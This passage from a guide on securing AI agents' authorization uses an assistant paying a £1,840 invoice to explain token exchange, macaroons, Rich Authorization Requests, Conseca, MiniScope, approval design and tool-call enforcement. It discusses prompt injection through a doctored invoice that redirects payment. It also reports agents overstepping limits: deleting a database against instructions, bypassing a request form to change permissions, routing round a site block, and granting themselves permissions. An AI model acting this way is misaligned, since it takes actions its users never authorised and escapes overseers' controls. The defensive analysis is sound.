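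Macaroons, a type of token that a holder can restrict without contacting the issuer, build the comparison into the token. Let H(k, m) be a keyed hash, a short string that anyone with the key k can calculate from the text m. Nobody can work backwards from the result to the key. The bank has a secret key K and gives Dana a token with the value

s₀ = H(K, token number).

Dana's software adds a condition c₁, which limits the token to preparing and reading one payment of £1,840 to the supplier's account. It gives the assistant the token number, the condition and a new value

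s₁ = H(s₀, c₁).

The assistant adds c₂, "read only", and gives the checking agent both conditions and

s₂ = H(s₁, c₂).

When the checking agent makes a request, the bank starts from K and repeats the three calculations. If the result matches s₂, the conditions are intact, and the bank applies both. To remove "read only", the checking agent would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. It can only add conditions, and because a request must satisfy all of them, adding one never increases the agent's authority. Biscuits, a similar type of token, use public-key signatures, so a service can check them without the bank's secret key.

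According to South, token exchange centralizes control and makes revocation simpler, but each step has to wait for the server. Tokens such as macaroons suit looser networks of agents, but if Dana withdraws the assistant's authority, there is no ready way to revoke tokens further down the chain that others have already restricted and passed on. Token exchange is the better choice for Dana's firm because the chain is short and an extra call to the bank adds little delay.

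### What cryptography enforces and what it records

With either kind of token, the bank still has to do some of the work.

| Limit or statement | What cryptography contributes | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The checking agent may only read | In a macaroon, prevents the agent from removing the condition | The bank applies the condition to each request |
| The assistant may prepare £1,840 for one account | Prevents anyone from changing the limit unnoticed | The bank compares the limit with the payment instruction |
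| The assistant may use the token once | Nothing, because a copy is as good as the original | The bank remembers that someone has used it |
| The account belongs to the supplier | Nothing | Someone takes the number from the register and not the invoice |
| The assistant passed the task to the checking agent | Shows that the issuer made this statement | The issuer recorded the chain correctly |

Whether attenuation stops the doctored invoice depends on the fourth row. If the assistant's model reads the attacker's account number and the program writes it into the condition, cryptography will protect the wrong limit. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems in which a model chooses the permissions that seem to match the task. Attenuation prevents later agents from widening these permissions but can't correct them if the model chose badly.

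A limit on each token doesn't limit the total spent across tokens either. If the firm allowed Dana to pay £5,000 a day and she issued three grants of £1,840, each grant would be within the limit but the total would be £5,520, so the bank has to keep a running total. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that tracks budgets and past actions this way, and note that its guarantee depends on deciding requests one at a time. If the bank checked two payments at the same moment, each could appear to fit within the remaining budget even if together they exceeded it.

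The last row concerns the names in the token. After two exchanges, the checking agent's token might contain these claims:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "checking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim names the current actor, and the inner one names the actor before it. Under RFC 8693, the bank may base its access decision on Dana and the checking agent, but not on the assistant. The bank may still log the assistant's name or use it in an investigation.

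This precaution is sensible because the authorization server signs the token as a whole, and the standard doesn't require the assistant to sign its own step. If a faulty server omitted the assistant or added an agent that had played no part, the signature would still be valid. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a draft proposal, points out that without separately signed evidence from earlier steps, a service has to trust that the latest issuer preserved the chain faithfully. The draft would add this evidence as signed receipts.

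Other drafts address the same gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the path through successive exchanges. By June, a version of the draft let a company disclose every earlier actor, some of them or only the current one, which helps if it doesn't want to reveal its internal systems. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors across several kinds of token, including Transaction Tokens. None of these drafts was a finished standard when published, so a firm's bank or suppliers may not support them.

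### When several people share the assistant

A delegation token names one subject, but Dana, Sam from the warehouse and the contractor Priya may all give the assistant instructions in the same channel. According to South, OAuth was designed for individual users, and no popular protocol supports an agent that serves a group.

If the assistant had everyone's authority for the whole conversation, it could use Dana's authority to make a payment when Sam wrote "please pay this one too". This would repeat the compiler's mistake in Hardy's story, because the assistant would hold authority from several people with no rule for deciding whose to use. Limiting the assistant to what all three may do is safer but probably useless, since Sam and Priya can't make payments at all.

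It is better to obtain a separate token for each request, with the requester as the token's subject. The program around the model should choose the token based on the message's authenticated sender. If the model chose, a hidden instruction could cause it to use Dana's token for someone else's request. The answer also needs its own check, because everyone in the channel will see it. As in shared document search, it should draw only on documents that every reader may open.

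Some requests remain difficult to assign to one person. Dana might ask for a payment of £1,840, and Sam, who has counted the deliveries, might then correct the amount to £2,840. His information is useful, but he has no authority to change the payment, so the assistant should ask Dana and act only on her reply. If a payment needs the authority of two people, the bank should collect an approval from each, because a single token for "the finance team" wouldn't show that both had agreed.

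The assistant may also do work that isn't for any particular user, such as a nightly check for duplicate invoices. It should do this work under its own identity, with its own limited permissions. Doing it under Dana's name would make the log less accurate.

### When the user has gone offline

Suppose Dana asks for the payment at 17:00 on Thursday, but the supplier won't send a corrected invoice until midnight. By then, her ten-minute token will have expired and she will be asleep.

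The assistant could use a refresh token to obtain new access tokens. Jones and colleagues say that exchanging one temporary credential for another will typically not produce a refresh token, but that a server may issue one when a program has to work without the user present. The server should limit the refresh token to this task and set it to expire at a fixed time, such as Friday at noon.

Alternatively, the assistant could ask Dana when it is ready to act. A standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets it send a request to the identity provider, which sends a prompt to Dana's phone. She can approve or refuse when convenient, and the assistant can do other work while it waits. South notes that the request can include a message describing the action, so she doesn't have to remember what she asked for seven hours earlier. However, the invoice will have to wait until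 morning. Otsuka and colleagues also argue that the method doesn't scale to agents that make many requests.

The two methods suit different stages of the task. The assistant can use a limited refresh token to collect the invoice and check the register at midnight, since neither action moves money. If the amount and account match what Dana requested, it can prepare the payment under the same grant for her to approve on Friday. If either has changed, it needs a new instruction from her.

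A token can still be valid when the task is no longer wanted. Dana might pay the invoice herself at 18:00, or leave the firm that evening. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can continue delegated work after the agent that assigned it has changed its plan. Before preparing the payment, the program should check that the invoice is still unpaid and that Dana's grant still stands. The checking agent should likewise confirm that the assistant hasn't cancelled its request.

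### Whether to extend OAuth or replace it

Writers on agent identity disagree about how much these standards can handle. NIST would build on them, since many of the failures it describes come from ignoring long-recommended security practices. A firm can therefore greatly improve its own systems without waiting for a new protocol. But the same standards may not be enough for long chains of agents across several companies, and NIST itself expects them to evolve.

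South reaches a similar conclusion but is more specific about the limits. Existing OAuth methods work well when one organisation controls the systems and the user is present while the agent works. They may fall short when agents work across organisations, act long after the user's request or serve several people at once. South mostly proposes extending current standards, for example with tokens that name both the user and the agent.

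Otsuka and colleagues argue that OAuth assumes a person who is present to consent and a single step from one program to one service. But agents often work after the person has left and pass tasks to other agents. They say no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically, at the third or fourth step, which person authorised which agent to take which action. They conclude that designers can't simply extend the human identity system to agents and must start from first principles.

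The first part of this criticism is too strong. South and colleagues note that OAuth was designed from the start to let a program keep its access while the user is away. The user usually does have to be present at the beginning, so the difficulty is getting consent for actions that nobody foresaw then. The criticism about chains is more convincing, because RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors but doesn't let a service rely on that list, and the proposed fixes are still drafts.

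But a gap in OAuth doesn't show that OAuth needs replacing, since the drafts on actor chains would extend it by adding signed evidence to token exchange. Otsuka and colleagues also report that Block, a payments company, runs a combination of SPIFFE, OAuth and related standards in production. They cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. These figures support NIST's argument at least as well as that of Otsuka and colleagues, because firms that share keys haven't yet tried the better tools they already have.

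Their most fundamental objection is that a valid credential can't show whether an agent is still pursuing its user's purpose. For example, it wouldn't reveal that an assistant had followed hidden text in an invoice. The same would be true under a new protocol. For Dana's payment, which involves one bank and a short chain inside one firm, the existing standards are good enough if the bank supports them. When a chain runs through several companies' agents, the firm can't yet get reliable proof of every step. It should keep such chains short and have each company accept responsibility by contract for the agents it brings in.

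## Setting the permissions for a task, and when to ask a person

A token sent to the bank can include a limit, such as "£1,840 to one account", but somebody has to choose that limit first. Choosing it is hard because the assistant finds out what it needs only while it works.

The access it needs also depends on its plan. Suppose the invoice is a scanned image. The assistant could read it with software on the firm's own server or send it to an online text-recognition service. Both plans lead to the same payment, but the online service would receive a copy of the supplier's bank details. Zhou and Zhang point out that a plan may need every one of its permissions and still be more intrusive than the task requires. If G is the access the current grant allows and A(π) is the access that plan π needs, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

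A(π) ⊆ G.

An agent should ask for more access only if it can't find a plan that works with the access it has. Agents tend to choose more powerful tools than they need, which makes this harder to achieve. In a test that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 agents did so in more than 30% of cases.

Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages. The assistant would first get permission only to read the invoice mailbox and the supplier register. Once it has found the invoice and the account, it would request permission for the payment. The bank can then set a precise limit because the payment details are known.

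### Roles, scopes and Rich Authorization Requests

Firms typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at setup, covering every tool its role might need, according to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. An OAuth scope can be narrower than a role, but AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the usual flow doesn't tie the resulting authority to a task's objective or to when the task ends. Some tasks don't fit a fixed scope. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", where the permitted amount depends on the balance at the time.

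Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension, let a program describe in detail the access it wants. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a parameter called `authorization_details`, which holds one or more structured descriptions. Each description has a type, which determines the fields it may contain.

| | Fixed role | Broad scope | Rich Authorization Request |
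|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Accounts-payable staff" | "payments" | One payment of £1,840 to one account |
| When someone sets the limit | When the firm installs the agent | When Dana connects it to the bank | When the assistant knows the payment details |
| Preparing £18,400 by mistake | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Preparing £1,840 for an attacker's account | Allowed | Allowed | Refused, if the limit names the account in the register |

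Adapted from the payment example in the standard, the request to "pay £1,840 to this supplier once, today" might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "GBP", "amount": "1840.00" },
  "creditorName": "supplier's name in the register",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "supplier's account in the register" },
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "invoice number",
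  "maxUses": 1,
  "validUntil": "2026-10-08T23:59:59+01:00"
}
```

At Dana's bank, "initiate" would mean preparing the payment, which she still has to approve. The last two fields are invented. The standard's common fields cover locations, actions, types of data, a resource identifier and levels of privilege, but not "once" or "today", so the bank would have to define fields for those. If it hasn't, its authorization server must refuse the whole request, because the standard forbids the server to process fields it doesn't know. Refusal is inconvenient but safe, since the firm never gets a token it wrongly believes is limited to one use.

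The firm also has to find out which fields the bank accepts, and RAR provides no standard way for a program to look this up. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft by an author at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes one, along with a standard error for requests that lack required details.

There is also no standard way to tell whether one request asks for more than another. In one example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a program that already has a detailed payment grant sends a shorter request with only the type and the payment service's address. This asks for everything the grant allows at that service, so a server that assumed fewer fields meant less authority could make a serious mistake. Each bank therefore has to write comparison rules for its own request types. The bank must also return the details it has granted, although it may leave out some values.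 The assistant's program should compare these details with what it requested.

### A policy written before the agent reads the invoice

It would take Dana longer to write such a request than to pay the invoice herself. Researchers have therefore tried to derive the permissions from the task. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, present a system called Conseca, which uses a separate model to write the policy:

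1. Conseca gives this model the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context that the developer has chosen to trust.
2. The model writes a policy that specifies which tool calls the agent may make and with what arguments, and gives a reason for each rule in plain language.
3. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary code compares it with the policy.
4. If the policy allows the action, the program carries it out. If not, the agent receives the reason and can propose something else.

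For Dana's request, the trusted context could include the supplier register. The policy might then allow a payment only if it is for £1,840 and goes to the account in the register. The model that writes the policy never reads the invoice, so the hidden text can't change the rules. Even if the assistant's own model follows that text, the check will refuse the payment.

Tsai and Bagdasarian of Google tested Conseca on an agent that managed files and email on a Linux computer. They wrote 20 tasks by hand and ran them five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

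| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca stopped the agent from completing two tasks, about as many as the permissive fixed policy, which blocked no inappropriate actions. The evidence on security is thinner, because it comes from one planted email. The email contained an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. With Conseca, the program blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

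The method works less well when a detail of the task appears only in material the policy model isn't allowed to read. If Dana says "pay whatever this supplier has billed us", the amount is only in the invoice, so the policy must either leave the amount open or block the payment. The firm also has to trust the policy model's judgement and the developer's choice of what context to give it. If an attacker changes the account number in the supplier register, the policy will allow payment to the attacker's account. Conseca also checks each action separately, so a policy that allows a payment of £1,840 would allow the same payment twice.

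### The smallest permissions that cover a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, leave the model out of the decision about permissions. Their system takes the agent's plan and calculates the smallest set of existing scopes that would cover it:

1. MiniScope reads each service's documentation to find out which operations each scope allows, and arranges the scopes from broad to narrow.
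2. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.
4. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks for them. The user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
5. The agent receives a session token. MiniScope checks every call made with it and adds the user's real credentials only to permitted calls, so the agent never holds them.

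Suppose the bank offered three scopes:

| Scope | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| View | Check status, read history | 2 |
| Prepare | Check status, prepare, cancel | 3 |
| Full | Check status, read history, prepare, cancel, approve, add payee | 6 |

The assistant plans to check the status of an earlier payment and prepare a new one. Let each x be 1 if the solver chooses that scope and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

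2x(View) + 3x(Prepare) + 6x(Full)

subject to one condition for each call:

- checking status: x(View) + x(Prepare) + x(Full) ≥ 1
- preparing a payment: x(Prepare) + x(Full) ≥ 1.

The answer is Prepare alone, at a cost of 3. A simpler program that chose the narrowest scope for each call separately would take View for the status check and Prepare for the payment, giving the assistant unnecessary access to the payment history. Overlaps like this are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

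Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a model had invented for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. They also asked language models to choose the smallest set of scopes, and counted MiniScope's own answer as correct. Commercial models matched it in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. Using a language model added about 50,000 tokens and $0.063 to each request in the most complex setting. The match rates don't show how many attacks MiniScope would stop.

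Their results from real products are more persuasive. They examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services and found six that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that covered 50 operations when it needed only 32. The extra access allowed it to change and delete emails, although the product only let users read them.

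The choice of cost also matters, because counting operations treats approving a payment as no worse than checking its status. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best answer. If the bank also had a scope for checking status and cancelling payments, it would tie with View at a cost of 2 for a plan that only checks status, and neither scope contains the other. A firm worried about confidentiality would choose the new scope, which doesn't give access to the payment history, while one worried about missed payments would choose View, which doesn't allow cancelling. Zhu and colleagues allow other cost models, so a firm could set each operation's cost by the harm it could do.

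MiniScope treats the agent's model and anything a service returns as untrusted, but it assumes that services behave as documented and that the user makes sensible decisions. In one of the researchers' examples, an email about a film night contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail, and the user can see that something is wrong. The doctored invoice would not cause such a request, because preparing a payment to the attacker uses the same operation as paying the supplier, with a different account number. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks of this kind from what MiniScope prevents.

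### Comparing requested tools with the task

MiniScope calculates permissions for whatever plan the agent submits and leaves the user to notice a bad one. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, have the authorization server compare the agent's request with the original task:

1. A trusted relay records the user's request before the agent receives it, and sends a copy to the authorization server.
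2. The agent decides which tools it needs and asks for access to them through the relay.
3. A model on the server reads the recorded task and the name and description of each requested tool, then judges whether the tool suits the task.
4. The server issues a token for the tools that pass. The token should stop working when the task ends.

To test the matching, the researchers collected 352 tools from 12 public MCP servers and had GPT-4o write tasks that needed one, two or three of them. They then simulated correct and incorrect requests. Most of the incorrect requests named another tool from the same server, and the rest named one from an unrelated server. GPT-4o also acted as the judge.

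| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Approved requests that were appropriate | Appropriate requests that it approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 89% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 81% | 57% |

The last column is the most worrying for Dana's firm, because paying an invoice needs three tools: the mailbox, the register and the bank. If the judge approves each tool with a probability of 0.57, independently of the others, it will approve all three in about 19% of tasks (0.57³). The other 81% would lack at least one tool, which is close to the 78% false-negative rate that El Helou and colleagues report for three-tool tasks. On Toucan, a public dataset whose tasks often spell out each step, the judge approved 86% of the appropriate requests in three-tool tasks. So more explicit instructions from Dana would probably help, and a newer model might too.

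Wrong approvals may be more common in practice than in this test, because the researchers chose the incorrect tools at random, whereas an attacker would choose one that sounded relevant. The firm would have to trust the relay, the judge and the tools' descriptions. The judge would also approve the payment tool for the doctored invoice, because the task needs that tool.

The firm doesn't need any of the three systems for an assistant with one narrow job. It can write a payment request like the one above as a template and have ordinary code fill in the account from the register. Deriving permissions automatically is more useful for general assistants, whose tasks nobody can list in advance.

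### Whether an agent should inherit its user's rights

Many agents get the same access as their user. This is convenient because the firm doesn't have to maintain a second set of permissions, and the agent seldom stops partway through a task because it lacks permission. It can also seem harmless. If Dana is allowed to read every supplier contract, an assistant that reads one for her reveals nothing she couldn't have found herself.

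Michael Scott, who runs security at the vendor Immuta, rejects this in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He argues that firms should trust agents less than the people they work for, because agents may do a task in ways nobody anticipated and find connections in data that a person would overlook. Dana could open 400 contracts and compare their prices, but she never would. An agent could do it in minutes, and an attacker who misled the agent could use the result.

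In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala describes his team's test of an assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly. No attacker was involved, but if the assistant had been using an administrator's account, a remark about a deadline could have changed who had access.

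The main objection to giving agents fewer rights is that they will lack some they need, as the results for three-tool tasks show. But a firm can use the user's rights as an upper limit and the task's permissions to narrow them. OpenFGA's *task based authorization*, the documentation for an authorization system, recommends two checks: one that the user has access to the resource, and another that the task has permission for the action. The assistant may then do only what is in

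A(Dana) ∩ A(task).

If Dana loses access to a folder, the assistant loses it too, without anyone editing the task. Noyan proposes a similar scheme in which the role sets the maximum permissions, a classifier narrows them for each task, and company rules forbid dangerous combinations of tools.

This arrangement is better than full inheritance for any action that changes data or moves money. The firm can grant broader read access if the data are harmless and the agent has no way to send them out.

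### Whether permissions can follow intent

Some vendors want permissions to depend on what an agent is trying to achieve. Apelblat, who co-founded one of them, Token Security, argues for this in *The role of intent in securing AI agents*. Two agents may use the same cloud interfaces, one to observe and the other to make changes, and a shared role would give both the same broad access. He would give each agent a written profile of its approved aims and limits, and activate its permissions only when its declared intent and circumstances fit that profile. An agent that started an unexpected task would lose its access.

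*Beyond OAuth* takes the idea further with a design called PAuth, in which the user's specific task is itself the authorization. Services would permit only the operations that the task implies, without asking the user to grant separate permissions, and no permission would remain after the task ends.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that dividing a task into permitted operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. South and colleagues think natural language is not enough on its own to set permissions, because users give poor instructions, attackers inject text, and auditors struggle to check the result. They propose translating the user's words into structured permissions that a person can review.

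A request that a trusted program recorded before the agent read anything is useful evidence of what the user wanted, and both Conseca and the relay use it this way. A purpose that the agent declares for itself is much weaker evidence, because the assistant would still declare that it was paying a supplier's invoice for Dana after following the hidden text in the doctored invoice. A service can't check that declaration, but it can check limits derived from it.

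| What an agent might declare | What a service can check |
|---|---|
| "I am paying this supplier's invoice" | The account matches the register, the amount is £1,840 and the invoice is unpaid |
| "I am only looking at the cloud settings" | The token allows reading and no changes |
| "I am deleting old test files" | The files are in the test folder and more than 90 days old |
| "I need this contract to answer Dana" | Dana may read it, and the task's permission covers it until 17:00 |

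The second row would be enough to tell Apelblat's two agents apart without reference to intent. Written profiles still help people supervise agents. A manager can judge whether an agent should "match invoices to deliveries" far more easily than she can review a thousand technical permissions, and behaviour that doesn't fit the profile can prompt someone to investigate. But a service can't enforce a profile until somebody translates it into limits like those in the right-hand column.

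### What an approval should contain

Some questions need a person's judgement. If a genuine supplier changes banks, the register will be out of date, and someone has to ring the supplier on a known number before the firm pays. A person also needs to decide whether to grant an agent's request for more than its policy allows. According to Zhou and Zhang, Progent, which checks tool calls as the agent runs, requires approval before its policy can expand.

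The supplier and the amount aren't enough for Dana to spot the doctored payment. Her approval screen should also show:

- the full account number, with a clear warning if it differs from the register
- the invoice number, and whether the firm has already paid it or tried to
- the agent that prepared the payment
- what her approval allows, which is one payment before midnight.

The bank, or a program separate from the agent, should build this screen from the payment instruction itself. If the assistant's model writes the summary, the hidden text can influence what Dana reads.

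Her approval should then apply only to what she saw. The bank could calculate a fingerprint

h = H(account, amount, currency, invoice number, deadline)

and attach her approval to *h*. If the assistant later changes the account number, the fingerprint changes and the approval no longer applies. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, SUDP, that works on a similar principle. The user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the matching operation.

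An approval, like a token, should expire because the facts it was based on can change. In Vuppala's design, an employee's unused confirmation expires. Before changing any access, the system checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority. The bank could likewise recheck Dana's payment limit just before releasing the money.

The approval should also work only once, or the firm could pay twice. But if the bank's reply goes missing, the assistant must be able to retry safely. Vuppala's system gives an identical retry the original tracking number and doesn't create a second request. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may not repeat a request exactly. After a timeout, for example, the assistant might split the payment into two of £920. Neither would match the approved fingerprint, so the bank would ask Dana again. She would need to know that the original £1,840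 may already have gone through.

The agent must not be able to give the approval itself. If the assistant works in a browser where Dana is signed in to the bank, it can click "Approve" as easily as she can. Typing "yes" in a chat is no safer if the model relays her answer to the bank. Vuppala would accept a signed-in session for routine requests, but for riskier ones he wants something the agent can't produce, such as a biometric check or a tap to use a passkey (a sign-in key stored on the user's device). Dana could approve the payment this way on her phone, which the assistant can't access. The prompt should never ask her for a password or code that the assistant could use later. NIST warns that agents could obtain credentials this way through MCP's feature for requesting more information from a user. The firm also needs a record of what Dana saw and approved.

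### How many prompts a person can handle

Even a well-designed approval request fails if the user has stopped reading the requests. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks that send someone sign-in notifications until they approve one. An agent that asks too often can train its user to click "allow" just to keep the work moving.

Zhu and colleagues describe four common arrangements for when an agent asks the user for approval. Claude asked about every call when a user connected a custom MCP server. Codex asked only about actions it classed as high-risk, such as network access. The standard connectors for ChatGPT and Claude asked once, when the user connected a service, and many custom agents never asked.

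In the MiniScope paper's simulation of three months of Gmail use, the system asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. The users were also simulated, one of them by a language model. The paper cites earlier studies that found rates of 10–20% for agents that operate screens or websites, and 30–60% for sensitive work such as clinical tasks. None of these figures measure how often people read the question before they approve.

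Suppose the accounts-payable assistant makes 120 calls a day and the firm's rules flag 30% of them. Dana gets

120 × 0.30 = 36 prompts a day,

or one about every 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. If she spends 30 seconds on each, they take 18 minutes. The interruptions are probably a bigger problem than the time.

The firm can reduce the number by approving some classes of action in advance:

| Class of action | Prompts a day | Approved in advance? | Prompts left |
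|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices and supplier records | 18 | Yes, in this mailbox and register only | 0 |
| Payments up to £100 to accounts unchanged for 90 days | 10 | Yes, up to £1,000 a day in total | 0 |
| Larger payments | 6 | No | 6 |
| Payments to new or changed accounts | 2 | No | 2 |
| Total | 36 | | 8 |

Dana now gets about one prompt an hour, and the £1,840 payment is still among them. In return, the firm accepts that nobody will check the small payments before the bank releases them. A dishonest supplier could send false invoices for £95 each, or a fault could make the assistant pay real ones twice. The daily cap limits the loss to £1,000 a day, or £5,000 if somebody reviews the payments only at the end of each working week. Without the cap, the firm could lose £5,000 in a few minutes through 50 payments of £100. Advance approval for reading is safe only while the assistant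 has no easy way to send out what it reads.

Even so, fewer prompts may catch more fraud. Suppose Dana notices 40% of fraudulent requests when she sees 36 prompts a day, and 90% when she sees eight. With 36 prompts, she misses 60% of them. If *s* is the share of fraudulent requests that fall within the pre-approved classes, the share that gets through with eight prompts is

s + 0.1(1 − s).

If *s* is 20%, this is 28%, less than half the original figure. Advance approval does worse only if *s* is above about 56%. These detection rates are invented, but the firm can measure its own by occasionally planting a false request and checking whether Dana refuses it.

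Grouping related calls also reduces the number of approvals. Zhou and Zhang suggest that several calls can share one approval if they carry out the same decision and its conditions still hold. When MiniScope grouped similar operations in the Gmail simulation, a security-conscious user needed a quarter as many confirmations as when she approved each kind of operation separately. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions in advance. Dana could approve one plan to read the mailbox, check the register and prepare the payment, and then see a second prompt with the final account number.

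The "always allow" button reduces prompts the most. In the simulation, a user who always chose it saw a few prompts at the start and none afterwards. Choosing it is reasonable for reading the supplier register, but for payments it would recreate the broad, permanent scope that the detailed request was meant to replace.

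## Enforcing limits on tool calls and data flows

Suppose the firm has decided that Dana's request allows one payment of £1,840 to the account in the supplier register. Writing these limits into the assistant's instructions is the easiest way to apply them, but it is unreliable because the model processes the instructions and the doctored invoice as one text and may follow either. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database despite instructions against destructive commands.

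Enforcement means that ordinary code outside the model can refuse a request. Every route to the action must pass through that code, and the agent must not be able to change the rules. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access-control system whose "YOLO" mode breaks the last condition. When a call is refused, a model works out which permission it needed and grants it, and the agent retries until the call succeeds. Every call is still checked, but Sharma and Grossman consider this mode not secure at all, apart from the log it leaves.

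### Five places to refuse a request

| Place | What a check there can see | What it usually misses | Payment to the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own framework | The user's request, each tool call and its arguments, and possibly where each value came from | What a tool does after it receives the call | Can refuse it, with a rule for the account |
| Gateway | Tool calls from every agent that uses the gateway | Tools built into an agent, and where values came from | Can refuse it, with a rule for the account |
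| The browser's network traffic | The request that a click produces | Why the agent clicked, and anything outside the browser | Can refuse it, if the request or page shows the account |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network addresses | The content of an encrypted request | Can't tell it from an honest payment |
| The service that owns the resource | The exact operation and the current state of the account | What the agent has read, and often who is behind the call | Can refuse it, if it knows which account Dana meant |

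*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses the operating system to enforce limits on MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user narrows this access to particular folders and web addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, a closed-off environment where the server has only that access.

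In tests with malicious servers, the container blocked one that secretly replaced the address of Google Maps with an attacker's, and stopped another from reading a private login key. It missed an attack similar to the doctored invoice. The description of a clock tool contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a different address. The container did not block the transfer because it used a permitted service.

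AgentBound added little delay, at most 0.6 milliseconds to an average operation and a few tenths of a second to a server's startup. A model can draft the manifests from a server's code. Bühler and colleagues sent drafts for 96 popular servers to the servers' developers, and about a quarter replied. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is a rough estimate, since it corresponds to 17 accepted drafts and four rejected ones.

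Browser agents need a different kind of check, because their framework may receive only the coordinates of a click. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, found that an agent blocked from opening a discussion site directly still reached it by searching for the site and clicking on the result. ceLLMate therefore checks the browser's requests, since a click can't change anything on a website without triggering a request. A file called an agent sitemap identifies which request places an order and which only displays the basket. A rule can then allow orders up to $50, whichever button the agent clicks.

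The site's developers or a trusted third party must write the sitemap, and ceLLMate adds no protection where an entry is missing or wrong. In a test of 11 page visits, ceLLMate increased the total time from 13.93 seconds to 14.94 with 100 sitemap entries and to 16.02 with 300. The website can't easily apply such limits itself. The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026), an account of a security vendor's own agent, notes that a server can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's when the two share a session.

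AC4A attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. An application arranges its resources in a tree, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and supplies a function that returns the resources a call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the user has granted everything it needs. In one demonstration, an agent with permission to read June 2026 could not read July or add an event in June. The same permissions applied when the agent used the calendar's website, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page before the agent saw them.

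For Dana's firm, one AC4A permission could cover payments to a supplier's account through both the bank's website and its payment interface. But AC4A can't directly express a limit such as "up to £5,000". Its permissions also last until somebody removes them, so the assistant could pay the same account twice. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A in two case studies and didn't measure how many attacks it stops.

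The bank is the best place for a final check because every payment ends there, whatever its route. But if the assistant works through an MCP server, the bank receives operations only from that server, as *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* notes, and may never learn Dana's limits. The firm therefore also needs a check close to the agent, where the task details are available.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

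Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a check between the agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments. In simplified form, the rule for Dana's payment might be:

```
allow prepare_payment when
    amount == 1840
    and currency == "GBP"
    and account == "supplier's account in the register"
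```

Conditions can also use ranges, lists and text patterns. When the assistant's model requests a payment, Progent does the following:

1. It selects the rules for `prepare_payment` and puts those that forbid calls before those that allow them.
2. It inserts the amount, currency and account from the call into each rule's conditions.
3. It applies the first rule whose conditions all hold.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

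A payment of £1,840 to the attacker's account meets the first two conditions but not the third, so Progent blocks it. By default, the model receives an explanation and can try other arguments. A rule can instead make Progent stop the agent or prompt the user for a decision.

The firm can build Progent into the agent or run it as a gateway. The gateway requires no changes to the agent's code, but it can't check tools that are built into the agent and don't use MCP.

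### How a Progent policy can change during a task

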